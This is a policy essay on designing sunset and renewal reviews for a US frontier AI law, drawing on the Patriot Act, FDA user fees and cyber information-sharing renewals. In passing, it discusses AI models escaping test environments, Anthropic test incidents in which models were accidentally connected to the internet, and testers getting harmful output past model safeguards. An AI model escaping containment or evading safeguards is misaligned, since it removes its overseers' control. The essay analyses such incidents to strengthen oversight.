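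Before the Patriot Act's first renewal deadline in 2005, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security offered anecdotes about how they used the law, according to FindLaw's *The Important but Flawed USA Patriot Act*. Senator Jon Kyl released a file showing that the Justice Department had not met requests for a comprehensive report on the expiring provisions.

Lauenroth (2025) defends sunset clauses in *Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, objecting that critics like Berman mistake correlation for cause, since Congress may attach expiry dates to sweeping powers that would have passed anyway. Lauenroth also makes the plausible but untestable claim that the 2001 authorization to use military force, which has no expiry date, would almost certainly have become narrower if it had one.

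Just Security's *Sunsets Need Sunshine* argues that reform of section 215, the basis for the phone records program, needed both the renewal deadline and Edward Snowden's disclosures. Congress renewed the section seven times before it restricted the program in 2015.

Berman's argument applies to preemption as much as to safety duties. A legislator who dislikes overriding state AI laws might accept it for three years, expecting a fresh review at the end. If Berman is right, that legislator should ask whether that review is likely.

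### Drug-review fees

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charges drug companies fees to help pay for reviewing their products. Congress first authorized the fees in 1992 and has renewed them six times, usually for five years. Industry fees made up more than 70 percent of the FDA's budget for human drugs in fiscal year 2025, according to *Characterizing public participation in Prescription Drug User Fee Act reauthorization, 2010–2021* (Ziaks, Koda and colleagues, 2026). The current authorization ends in September 2027.

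Before each renewal, the FDA and the drug industry negotiate in private. They agree on a "commitment letter" that sets out what the agency will do with the money, including how quickly it will review drugs. Congress then receives a package that the regulator and the regulated companies both support.

The process leaves a better public record than most lobbying does. U.S. Code's *Reauthorization; reporting requirements* requires the FDA to publish minutes within 30 days of each negotiating session, including any substantive proposals and significant disagreements. The agency must talk to patient and consumer groups at least once a month during the negotiations. It then has to publish its recommendations, take comments for 30 days, hold a public meeting and send Congress a final version by January 15, 2027, more than eight months before the fees expire.

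But companies get much more of the agency's time. FDA's *PDUFA VIII* page, where the agency posts its minutes, lists 57 sessions with industry between November 4, 2025, and January 8, 2026, and three with other groups over almost the same period. The ratio exaggerates the difference because many of the 57 were working groups on narrow subjects such as finance. More importantly, companies could bargain, while the other groups could only comment.

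Some of those other groups were connected to the industry. Ziaks and colleagues looked at 54 attendees of the public meetings held before the 2022 renewal and found that 45 (83 percent) had ties to drug companies, including financial ties, shared leadership and joint projects. A patient group can take a company's money and still speak for patients, but legislators should know about the money when they weigh what the group says.

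Public Citizen, a consumer group, asked in its *Comments regarding the beginning of negotiations regarding PDUFA VIII* (2025) for full participation in the negotiations and yearly estimates of how much illness and death newly approved drugs prevent or cause, but it got neither. Minutes from the FDA (2026) show that in April participants were still objecting to the lack of health measures and to the exclusion of independent researchers from meetings with industry. In May some asked the agency to publish its recommended changes to the statute as well as the letter. The FDA (2026) agreed to consider this but noted that doing so would depart from past practice.

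Eglovitch's *PDUFA VIII* (2026) reports that the FDA published the proposed commitment letter in August and that both main drug industry groups backed it. The public comment period closed on October 16, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). In the spring, American Action Forum's *PDUFA VIII* had predicted that comments were unlikely to reopen the agreement but could still influence the debate in Congress.

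The FDA's drug review fees have brought real benefits. *Yale experts urge reforming* (Hayes, 2025) summarizes a defense of them by some of the same researchers who criticize the negotiations. The average review of a new drug took 29 months before the fees, while standard reviews now take 12 months and priority reviews six. Public participation in the negotiations has also improved. The FDA held six meetings with outside groups during more than a year of talks before the last renewal, and seven between November 2025 and May 2026.

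Speed is easy to measure and companies care about it a great deal, which is probably why their negotiation with the regulator produced detailed targets for speed and none for patients' health. If frontier developers and the Commerce Department chose the measures for an AI law in the same way, Congress might learn how many days officials took to process an incident report but very little about whether anyone was safer.

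### The cyber information-sharing law

A renewal can stall even when almost everyone supports it. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits, including antitrust suits, when they share information about cyber threats with the government or each other. Since its original ten-year term ended, Congress has kept it going with short extensions attached to spending bills.

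| Expiry date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 30, 2025 | Lapsed for six weeks, until November 12 |
| January 30, 2026 | Lapsed until February 3 |
| September 30, 2026 | Congress extended it before the deadline |
| December 11, 2026 | No further extension as of early December |

Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) gives the dates of both lapses. DiMolfetta reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026) that the latest extension came in a stopgap funding bill in September.

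The main obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, who also blocked the chemical security extension in 2023. Paul chairs the Senate committee responsible for the law and won't support a long renewal unless it includes an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), the committee's senior Democrat, Gary Peters, accused Paul of confusing the law with CISA, the cybersecurity agency that shares its initials. Government pressure on social media is a serious subject, but it has little to do with whether the law helps companies defend their networks.

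Support for a long renewal is otherwise broad. A House committee voted unanimously in 2025 to extend the law through 2035, and senior Trump administration officials want a straightforward extension. Starks (2026) reports in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that 35 business groups asked Congress in November 2026 to put a ten-year renewal in the annual defense bill. Only the House version of that bill contains one.

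The business groups argued that recent AI incidents had made renewal more urgent, because AI systems can find and exploit software flaws quickly. Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call that there hadn't been "too much change" in sharing, although the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from starting. The business groups and Daniel know the field, but neither gave figures for how many threats companies shared before, during and after a lapse.

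Even a count might not settle the question, because the lapses were short and companies may have expected Congress to restore their protection retroactively. The February extension did so, according to Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*.

Congress has also missed the chance to update the law, and creating that chance is one of the main reasons to have an expiry date. The text predates generative AI, and Daniel thinks it should cover newer threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on a rival's outputs to copy its abilities. A series of stopgaps could similarly leave a frontier AI law's computing threshold unchanged while legislators argued about something else.

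### Whether evidence changes officials' minds

Officials respond to evidence when someone brings it to them. In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira, Rao and Santini describe two experiments involving 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In the first, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of studies and changed their beliefs after seeing them. They valued studies with larger samples more. In the second, telling a randomly chosen group of mayors about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters.

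Tax reminders are cheap and have no organized opponents, so this is probably close to the best case. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (2024), by DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, is less encouraging. It follows 30 American cities that had run 73 randomized trials of changes to their letters and other messages to residents. The cities adopted the tested change in only 27 percent of cases, even though the trials answered questions the cities themselves had asked. The strength of the evidence made little difference. The most important factor was whether the trial had altered a message the city already sent. Cities adopted 67 percent of those changes, compared with 12 percent of new messages.

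This kind of inertia normally protects an existing program, but an expiry date turns it against the program.

Officials can also misread evidence. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), Vivalt and Coville asked policymakers, development workers and researchers to estimate the effects of aid programs, then showed them study results. People changed their estimates more when the results were better than they expected than when they were worse. They also paid too little attention to how uncertain the results were. A legislator with the same habits would give too much weight to a favorable audit, and might treat a hacking score based on ten attempts as if it were based on a thousand.

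Policymakers also pay too little attention to the size of an effect. In *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact* (2024), Toma and Bell asked US government policymakers how much various programs were worth. The elasticity of their answers was 0.33, so doubling a program's impact raised the value they put on it by only about 26 percent. Showing two programs side by side, or restating the cost as a yearly amount per person helped, raised the elasticity by 0.20. Doubling the impact then raised the value by about 44 percent, compared with 100 percent under full sensitivity.

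The break-even calculation for an AI rule depends on this kind of judgment. A rule that lowers the yearly risk of a catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points is worth twice as much as one that lowers it by 0.1, but many officials would probably value the two almost equally. None of these studies tested a contested vote in which lobbyists argued against what the evidence supported, so they may overstate how much a good review would matter.

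### One story against many numbers

A vivid case can change people's opinions even when they know it is unusual. In *Insensitivity to Sample Bias* (1980), Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett had participants read about a woman who had spent many years on welfare. They told some participants that her case was typical and others that most people left welfare much sooner. Reading about her gave both groups harsher views of welfare recipients in general.

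The evidence that stories persuade people more than statistics do is weaker than commonly believed. In a well-known experiment from *Sympathy and Callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007), people who had just earned $5 gave an average of $2.38 to charity after reading about one hungry girl, but $1.14 after reading statistics about hunger. Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated the study with a larger sample in 2023 and found no such effect. A 2015 meta-analysis of health messages by Zebregs and colleagues found that statistics influenced beliefs and attitudes more than stories did, while stories had more influence on intentions.

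Because a renewal vote has a deadline, a story that comes out the week before could greatly affect the outcome. But legislators can also cite a story to justify a vote they already wanted to cast. It is hard to tell from their speeches alone whether the story changed any votes.

### Pressure on AI rules in 2026

AI companies and their critics were spending heavily on politics before any federal frontier law had passed. Leading the Future, a political group that can raise unlimited sums, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It favors a single national AI policy over separate state laws, and one of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Meta also set up its own political groups.

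On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Brad Carson, who as president of ARI criticized the FRONTIER Act's preemption, helped found the Public First network. Legislators facing a renewal deadline would know that both camps could pay for a campaign against them. This spending doesn't prove that anyone bought a vote, since donors often support candidates who already agree with them.

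Anthropic's proposals aren't necessarily neutral either. On October 16, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already in Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under Anthropic's draft, outside evaluators wouldn't need a license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could issue an order first and defend it afterward. Anthropic's draft would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that the company conceded was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

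A developer knows things about frontier models that legislators don't, so it makes sense for legislators to read its draft. They should judge the text by what it would require, whoever wrote it. A company can sincerely want regulation and still prefer rules it can easily comply with.

Proposals multiplied after the summer's incidents. California's governor ordered new safety regulations in September, and Australia's government began planning tighter rules after the Medicare breach. But an incident doesn't necessarily explain a proposal that follows it. The FRONTIER Act appeared in the same month that the Hugging Face breach became public, yet its sponsors had released the June draft weeks earlier. The business groups' letter shows that people can also use an AI incident to argue for renewing a law that isn't about AI.

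### Judging alarm and reassurance alike

Gersen worries that legislators will overreact to new and vivid dangers. Kysar points out that people can underreact too. They tend to avoid a certain loss now even when accepting it would prevent an uncertain later loss of equal expected value, and they interpret new information to fit what they already believe. If both mistakes are common, legislators have no good reason to be skeptical only of people who are worried.

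Anyone who dismisses the Hugging Face breach as a single anecdote shouldn't cite one delayed product launch as proof that the rules are too burdensome. If a developer says it has fixed a flaw and an employee says it hasn't, both claims need equal checking.

A single case can still be excellent evidence. If a company claims that its models can't escape a test environment, one confirmed escape proves it wrong. That escape doesn't show how often escapes happen, but it may reveal a cause that is also present at other companies.

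The Challenger disaster shows how a single accident can be evidence about a whole fleet. Investigators traced it to a joint in one of the booster rockets, where a rubber seal failed in cold weather. Every shuttle used boosters with the same kind of joint, so one accident was enough reason to ground them all. NASA redesigned the joint and didn't fly another shuttle for more than two and a half years. If the cause had been a tool that a worker left inside one booster, the explosion would have been much weaker evidence that the other shuttles were unsafe.

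The same distinction applies to Anthropic's test incidents, in which a configuration mistake connected models to the internet. The incidents are mainly evidence about Anthropic if the mistake was peculiar to one setup, but they are evidence about the industry if other developers also tell models that they are in a simulation and rely on a similar setting to keep them offline. Officials can find out by checking developers' setups. If they checked five developers and found the same weakness at four, legislators would have a finding about most of the industry, even though only one company had an accident.

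The incident's cause must also be something the rule could affect. An incident that a required audit would probably have caught is a good argument for keeping audits. If the incident happened despite a clean audit, that is a reason to ask what the auditor missed. An incident that no duty in the law would have prevented or exposed may justify a new rule, but it is weak evidence on whether to renew the old one.

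Legislators should examine success stories in the same way. If a developer reports that a safeguard stopped an attack, they should ask whether the attack would have worked without it and whether the safeguard would stop similar attacks. When people asked the first question about the NSA's phone records program, the agency's claims proved unsupported.

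## A review planned before the law takes effect

The dates in a temporary law limit how much evidence Congress can have when it votes on renewal. Suppose Congress enacted the June draft on July 1, 2027, so that its main duties and preemption expired on July 1, 2030. A reviewer would have to stop collecting evidence around October 1, 2029, to leave three months for writing a report and six for hearings, drafting and votes in both chambers.

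### The evidence calendar

The deadlines in this calendar come from the draft's text, published by the U.S. House of Representatives.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 1, 2027 | Enactment; preemption begins |
| December 28, 2027 | Last day for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to open its incident-reporting channel |
| January 1, 2028 | First incident summary due |
| July 1, 2028 | Safety frameworks due; first deadline to hire auditors |
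| January 1, 2029 | Second audit round; first incident summary that covers a full year |
| July 1, 2029 | Third audit round |
| September 30, 2029 | Last fiscal year of authorized funding ends |
| October 1, 2029 | Reviewer stops collecting evidence |
| January 1, 2030 | Incident summary for 2029 due |
| July 1, 2030 | Main duties, preemption and the Center expire |

If five developers were large enough to need audits, three rounds would produce at most 15 reports, and probably fewer, because the deadline is for hiring an auditor and the report comes later. If each audit took six months, only ten reports would arrive in time.

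Licensing could delay the audits further. The Commerce Department has 60 days to set up the Center and another three months to appoint its director, who might start as late as the end of November 2027. The director would then have seven months to write the licensing rules, take public comments and license enough auditors for five companies. The draft sets no deadline for the rules.

The first incident summary could cover as little as four days. The one due in January 2029 would cover a full year, but one year isn't enough to show a trend. The summary for 2029 would come too late for the main report, though the reviewer could add it in an update before the vote.

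The Center must also send two congressional committees a yearly assessment of the security-relevant abilities that AI systems have or may soon have. Two of these assessments should arrive before October 2029 and would help Congress judge whether the risk still exists.

### More time or an earlier start

Congress could get more evidence by making the law last longer or by starting the audits sooner.

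| Schedule | Most audit reports possible | Reports if each audit takes six months | Full-year incident summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years, as drafted | 15 | 10 | 1 |
| Three years, audits from January 2028 | 20 | 15 | 1 |
| Five years, audits from July 2028 | 35 | 30 | 3 |

A five-year term would more than double the number of audits and give Congress three years of incident data to compare. But the oldest audits would describe models that developers had probably retired. If preemption also lasted five years, states would have to wait two more years to regulate model development again.

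Starting the audits in January 2028 would add five reports without lengthening the law, but it would leave the Center's director about a month to license the auditors. Publishing incident summaries every six months would be easier, and would give the reviewer three summaries by October 2029 at almost no extra cost to developers.

Simply adding a three-year expiry date to the FRONTIER Act would make the problem worse. The U.S. House bill delays adequacy assessments until a year after the first auditor gets a license. If the first license came in July 2028, very large developers would have until July 2029 to hire an assessor, whose first report might not arrive until January 2030. The reviewer could finish collecting evidence before any adequacy report arrived. A law with that timetable should expire a fixed number of years after the audits begin, with a final cutoff in case they never do.

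### Choosing the measures in advance

Congress should write the review's criteria and a few main measures into the law, because otherwise each side can wait for the results and choose the ones it likes. Colorado and Texas write such criteria into law for reviews of their state agencies.

Suppose the rules have no effect and a review tracks 20 unrelated measures, each with a 5 percent chance of appearing to improve by luck and a 5 percent chance of appearing to get worse. There is a 64 percent chance that at least one will appear to improve and the same chance that at least one will appear to get worse, so supporters and opponents of renewal could both have something to cite. If the review has only three main measures, the chance of at least one lucky improvement falls to 14 percent.

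The three measures could be the share of severe weaknesses that developers fix within six months, how often testers can get past the safeguards on public models, and how often a required test changes a release decision. The law should also state how Congress would interpret the results. For example, it could specify that the audit duty needs amendment if developers fix fewer than half of the severe weaknesses in time.

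The main objection to planning the review in advance is that a test written into law in 2027 could be useless by 2029, and that developers may focus on whatever it measures. The statute should therefore specify what to measure and let the reviewer choose the test. To replace a test, the reviewer would have to announce the change before seeing new results and use both the old and new tests for a while.

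### A baseline under state law

Under the June draft, preemption would begin at enactment, but the main federal duties, the framework and audit requirements, would begin a year later. During that year, states probably couldn't enforce their rules on model development. A reviewer who used only that year as a baseline might credit the federal law with improvements that only restored what California, New York and Illinois had already required.

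The reviewer also needs data from the year before enactment. The law can require developers to preserve and hand over the logs, test schedules and budgets they still have from that year, though this would add to compliance costs and some records would be incomplete. A developer might also distort the comparison by searching very thoroughly for old incidents if it wanted the rules to look effective, or hardly searching if it wanted them to lapse. An outside team should therefore search both periods with the same method.

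The duty to keep records should outlast the rest of the law, so that the records are available for the renewal vote and for some time after it. The June draft requires developers and auditors to keep full audit reports for five years, but that requirement is in section 112 and would expire with it. A company could then delete a 2029 report in 2030, while Congress was debating whether to revive the law.

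### An outside reviewer

The Center would know more about the rules than any other agency, but it would be judging its own work while its future depended on the result. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) would be a better reviewer. It works for Congress, the president can't dismiss its head, and its review of the chemical security program found a flaw in how officials measured success. The Center should still submit a self-evaluation and respond to the GAO's draft, since an outsider can misunderstand a technical program.

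The GAO would need outside experts and new legal powers. The June draft gives auditors access to developers' unredacted records and lets the Center see the full audit reports, but it doesn't give the GAO access to either. It also bars the Center from publishing information that companies supply for its general work without their consent, and bars governments from using that information to regulate the company that supplied it. Congress should explicitly exempt the renewal review from both limits. Otherwise a developer could argue that its own data can't be used to support a finding about the rules that apply to it.

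To limit the risk of theft, the GAO could read the most sensitive files at the developer's offices and keep only its notes. It would write a public summary and give developers 30 days to object to specific passages. The GAO should make the final decision on those objections and briefly explain anything it leaves out.

The reviewer also needs money that won't run out early. The Center's authorized funding would end nine months before the law did. The Center could spend what was left and collect fees, but Congress should fund the review separately and in advance.

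### Studies from interested parties

Both House proposals would make licensed auditors disclose their funding, but neither has a similar rule for studies that companies, unions, think tanks and advocacy groups send to Congress before a renewal vote.

Anyone who submits a study to the reviewer should disclose who paid for it, whether the funder could change or suppress it, and who supplied the data. Organizations that submit studies should also disclose their largest general donors, because a company can fund a think tank without paying for a particular report. Some donors will object to losing their privacy, which an exemption for small donations would partly address. Readers may also dismiss a sound study because of who paid for it, but the reviewer can limit this by checking every study's methods the same way.

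Disclosure doesn't reveal studies that nobody submits. A trade group could commission five cost estimates and send in only the highest. Groups that want the reviewer to rely on their studies should have to register each one before it begins, so that the reviewer can ask about any they don't submit.

### A guaranteed vote

Even a good review may never get a floor debate. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, even in a month when debate over slowing frontier AI dominated technology policy and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models.

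Congress could write a guaranteed vote into the law. Senators already can't filibuster resolutions that overturn new agency regulations, because Congress has a separate procedure for them. A similar procedure could bring a bill based on the reviewer's recommendation to the floor of both chambers by, say, April 2030. This would prevent a single senator from blocking a renewal that nearly everyone else supported, the way one did with chemical plant security.

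The guarantee would have limits, because each chamber can change its own rules, so a determined majority could cancel the vote, and the president could veto the result. A vote without amendments would give the reviewer much power over the text. A reviewer that expected Congress to reject an honest recommendation might offer a more popular one. To reduce this temptation, the reviewer should publish its findings before it makes a recommendation, and Congress should allow a limited number of amendments.

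### Separate votes on duties and preemption

Congress should vote separately on frameworks, incident reports, audits and preemption, so that it can keep a duty that worked and discard one that failed. But with separate votes, safety advocates would lose their leverage to demand audits in return for preemption, and Congress might then renew only preemption.

Congress could avoid this by preempting state rules in each of the FRONTIER Act's three areas (transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting) only while a matching federal duty was in force. If Congress then dropped the audits, states could require their own, but they still couldn't add to the federal reporting rules. Starting preemption in each area at the same time as the federal duty would also address ARI's complaint that preemption would begin years before there were enough auditors.

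This would make the law more complicated and leave companies less sure which rules applied. Developers would still have a reason to support each federal duty, because if that duty lapsed, they would face state rules in the same area.

### What happens if Congress is deadlocked

The default matters most when the evidence is thin, since few legislators will then change their minds.

| Default | Result of a deadlock | Who gains from delay |
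|---|---|---|
| Lapse | Duties, preemption and the Center end | Developers who prefer state laws to federal audits, and states that want their authority back |
| Automatic one-year extension | Everything continues for a year | Anyone content with the current law, including developers who value preemption more than they mind the audits |
| Continuation unless an official makes an adverse finding | Everything continues indefinitely | Supporters of whatever is in force |

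If the federal rules lapse unless renewed, their supporters have a reason to collect good evidence, and a useless rule is less likely to survive through inertia. But companies that oppose the rules also have a reason to withhold data. Letting the rules lapse by mistake would be hard to reverse, because the Center's staff would leave and auditors would lose their clients. Anyone able to block the renewal bill could also demand an unrelated concession, as the fights over surveillance and cyber information-sharing showed.

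An automatic extension would prevent an accidental lapse. One more year would also provide up to ten more audit reports and another full-year incident summary. But Congress might come to treat the later date as the real deadline, and repeated extensions would make the law permanent without a review.

If a rule continued unless an official made a finding against it, companies that oppose a duty would have a reason to release evidence against it. But thin evidence rarely supports a firm finding of any kind, so almost any rule would survive if officials had to show that it doesn't reduce catastrophic risk. This default would also work badly for preemption, because developers who benefit from preemption could keep it by revealing as little as possible.

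The Constitution rules out some versions of these defaults. In 1986 the Supreme Court struck down part of a deficit-reduction law because it gave executive power to the head of the GAO, whom Congress can remove. So a GAO finding probably couldn't end a legal duty by itself. If the Commerce Secretary made the finding instead, the regulator would be judging its own program. Congress also can't copy the European rule that lets one chamber stop an automatic renewal, because in 1983 the Court held that a single chamber can't exercise such a veto.

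A single one-year extension, followed by a lapse, is probably the best choice for a first frontier law. It should apply only under conditions anyone can check, such as a late GAO report or fewer than ten finished audits by October 2029. The whole law should continue for that year, including the Center and preemption, so that neither side gets what it wants by waiting. A developer that liked the current law could still try to cause an extension by delaying its audit, so Congress should not count an audit as missing if the developer caused the delay.

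### More incidents, reported faster

A renewal vote requires four findings: whether the risk remains, whether the rule reduces it, whether the reduction justifies the burden, and whether renewal is better than what would replace the rule. Three invented records show how a reviewer could use these findings.

Suppose developers logged 30 serious incidents in the year before the law was enacted, and outsiders typically learned of them 40 days after the developer did. In the year to June 2029, developers report 48 incidents, typically nine days after learning of them. Journalists and victims independently find ten incidents in each year, of which developers had recorded four in the earlier year and eight in the later one.

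The risk clearly remains. The number of reports rose by 60 percent, but the outside lists suggest that developers went from catching 40 percent of incidents to 80 percent, so the estimated total fell from 75 to 60. With only ten outside cases a year, that fall could easily be due to chance. The faster reporting is better evidence that the rule worked, especially if many reports arrived just before the 15-day deadline.

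Incident reports cost little compared with audits, so the reporting duty probably justifies its burden. But if the federal law lapsed, New York could again enforce its 72-hour deadline, and officials there might hear of incidents sooner than they do under the federal law. The record supports renewing the reporting duty and amending it to require reports within 72 hours. It contains almost no evidence on whether to keep the audits.

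Without the outside lists, the two kinds of evidence would conflict. Legislators would see more incidents and faster reports, but could not tell whether models had become more dangerous or developers had become better at noticing incidents. They should still renew the reporting duty, because ending it would make this even harder to determine.

### Clean audits and more capable models

In another record, the auditors conclude in all 15 audits that the developers complied and had adequate safeguards. Over the same period, the best model's success rate on a fixed set of hacking tasks rises from 20 to 85 percent with its safeguards off. With safeguards on, testers using the same methods each time get harmful help in 15 percent of attempts, up from 5 percent.

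The risk has grown, but it isn't clear that the audits reduce it. The auditors and the testers could both be right, because the June draft's adequacy test weighs benefits against risk. A model could become more dangerous and still pass if it also became more useful. The auditors could also have been lenient or used outdated methods, so a second team should recheck a sample of the auditors' work before Congress relies on it.

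The higher risk makes an effective rule more valuable. Suppose the rules cost $100 million a year, a catastrophe would cause $100 billion in harm, and the rules prevent a tenth of the risk. If the yearly probability of a catastrophe without the rules is 0.5 percent, they prevent an expected $50 million in harm a year and aren't worth their cost. At 2 percent, they prevent $200 million and are worth it. But this assumes the rules still prevent a tenth of the risk from the newer models, which the safeguard tests give reason to doubt.

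This record supports amending the rules. Congress should keep the audits but require auditors to test safeguards against current attacks, and someone other than the developer should choose the auditor. A two-year renewal would be better than a long one because the evidence is changing quickly. Letting the rules lapse would be hard to defend because only Illinois requires outside evaluations, and most of the audits might end just as models became more dangerous.

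### No incidents, high costs and unchanged conduct

Finally, suppose developers report no incidents between January 2028 and June 2029 and spend $60 million a year on work the rules require. Their internal records show that they run the same tests as before, and no required test has changed a release decision.

Eighteen months without a catastrophe would reveal little about the risk, but 18 months without any serious incident would be surprising. If developers had previously averaged three serious incidents a year, the chance of seeing none in that time would be about 1 percent. Models may have become safer, or developers may have stopped reporting incidents. To find out which, the reviewer should compare the reports with the companies' own logs and with incidents that victims and journalists found. Capability tests should also show whether the danger has gone.

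The reviewer should also explain any finding that costs were high but conduct didn't change. If developers would have spent $50 million of the $60 million anyway, the rules are cheap and do little. If the rules caused most of the spending, the money probably went to paperwork and auditors' fees. The reviewer should check whether developers plan to cut testing once the rules expire, because the law may have kept their conduct from getting worse.

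If the logs confirm that there were no incidents, most of the spending is new and nobody planned to cut testing, Congress should let the framework and audit duties lapse, along with preemption in those areas. State laws would then apply again, and if complying with them cost $50 million, the saving would be only $10 million a year.

Congress should decide separately whether to renew the reporting duty. It costs much less than the audits, and a developer with no incidents has almost nothing to report. But if the reviewer found that a developer had knowingly hidden a serious incident, the absence of reported incidents would no longer be evidence of safety. Congress should then keep the reporting duty, enforce it, and extend the other duties for a year while the reviewer checks the rest of the record.
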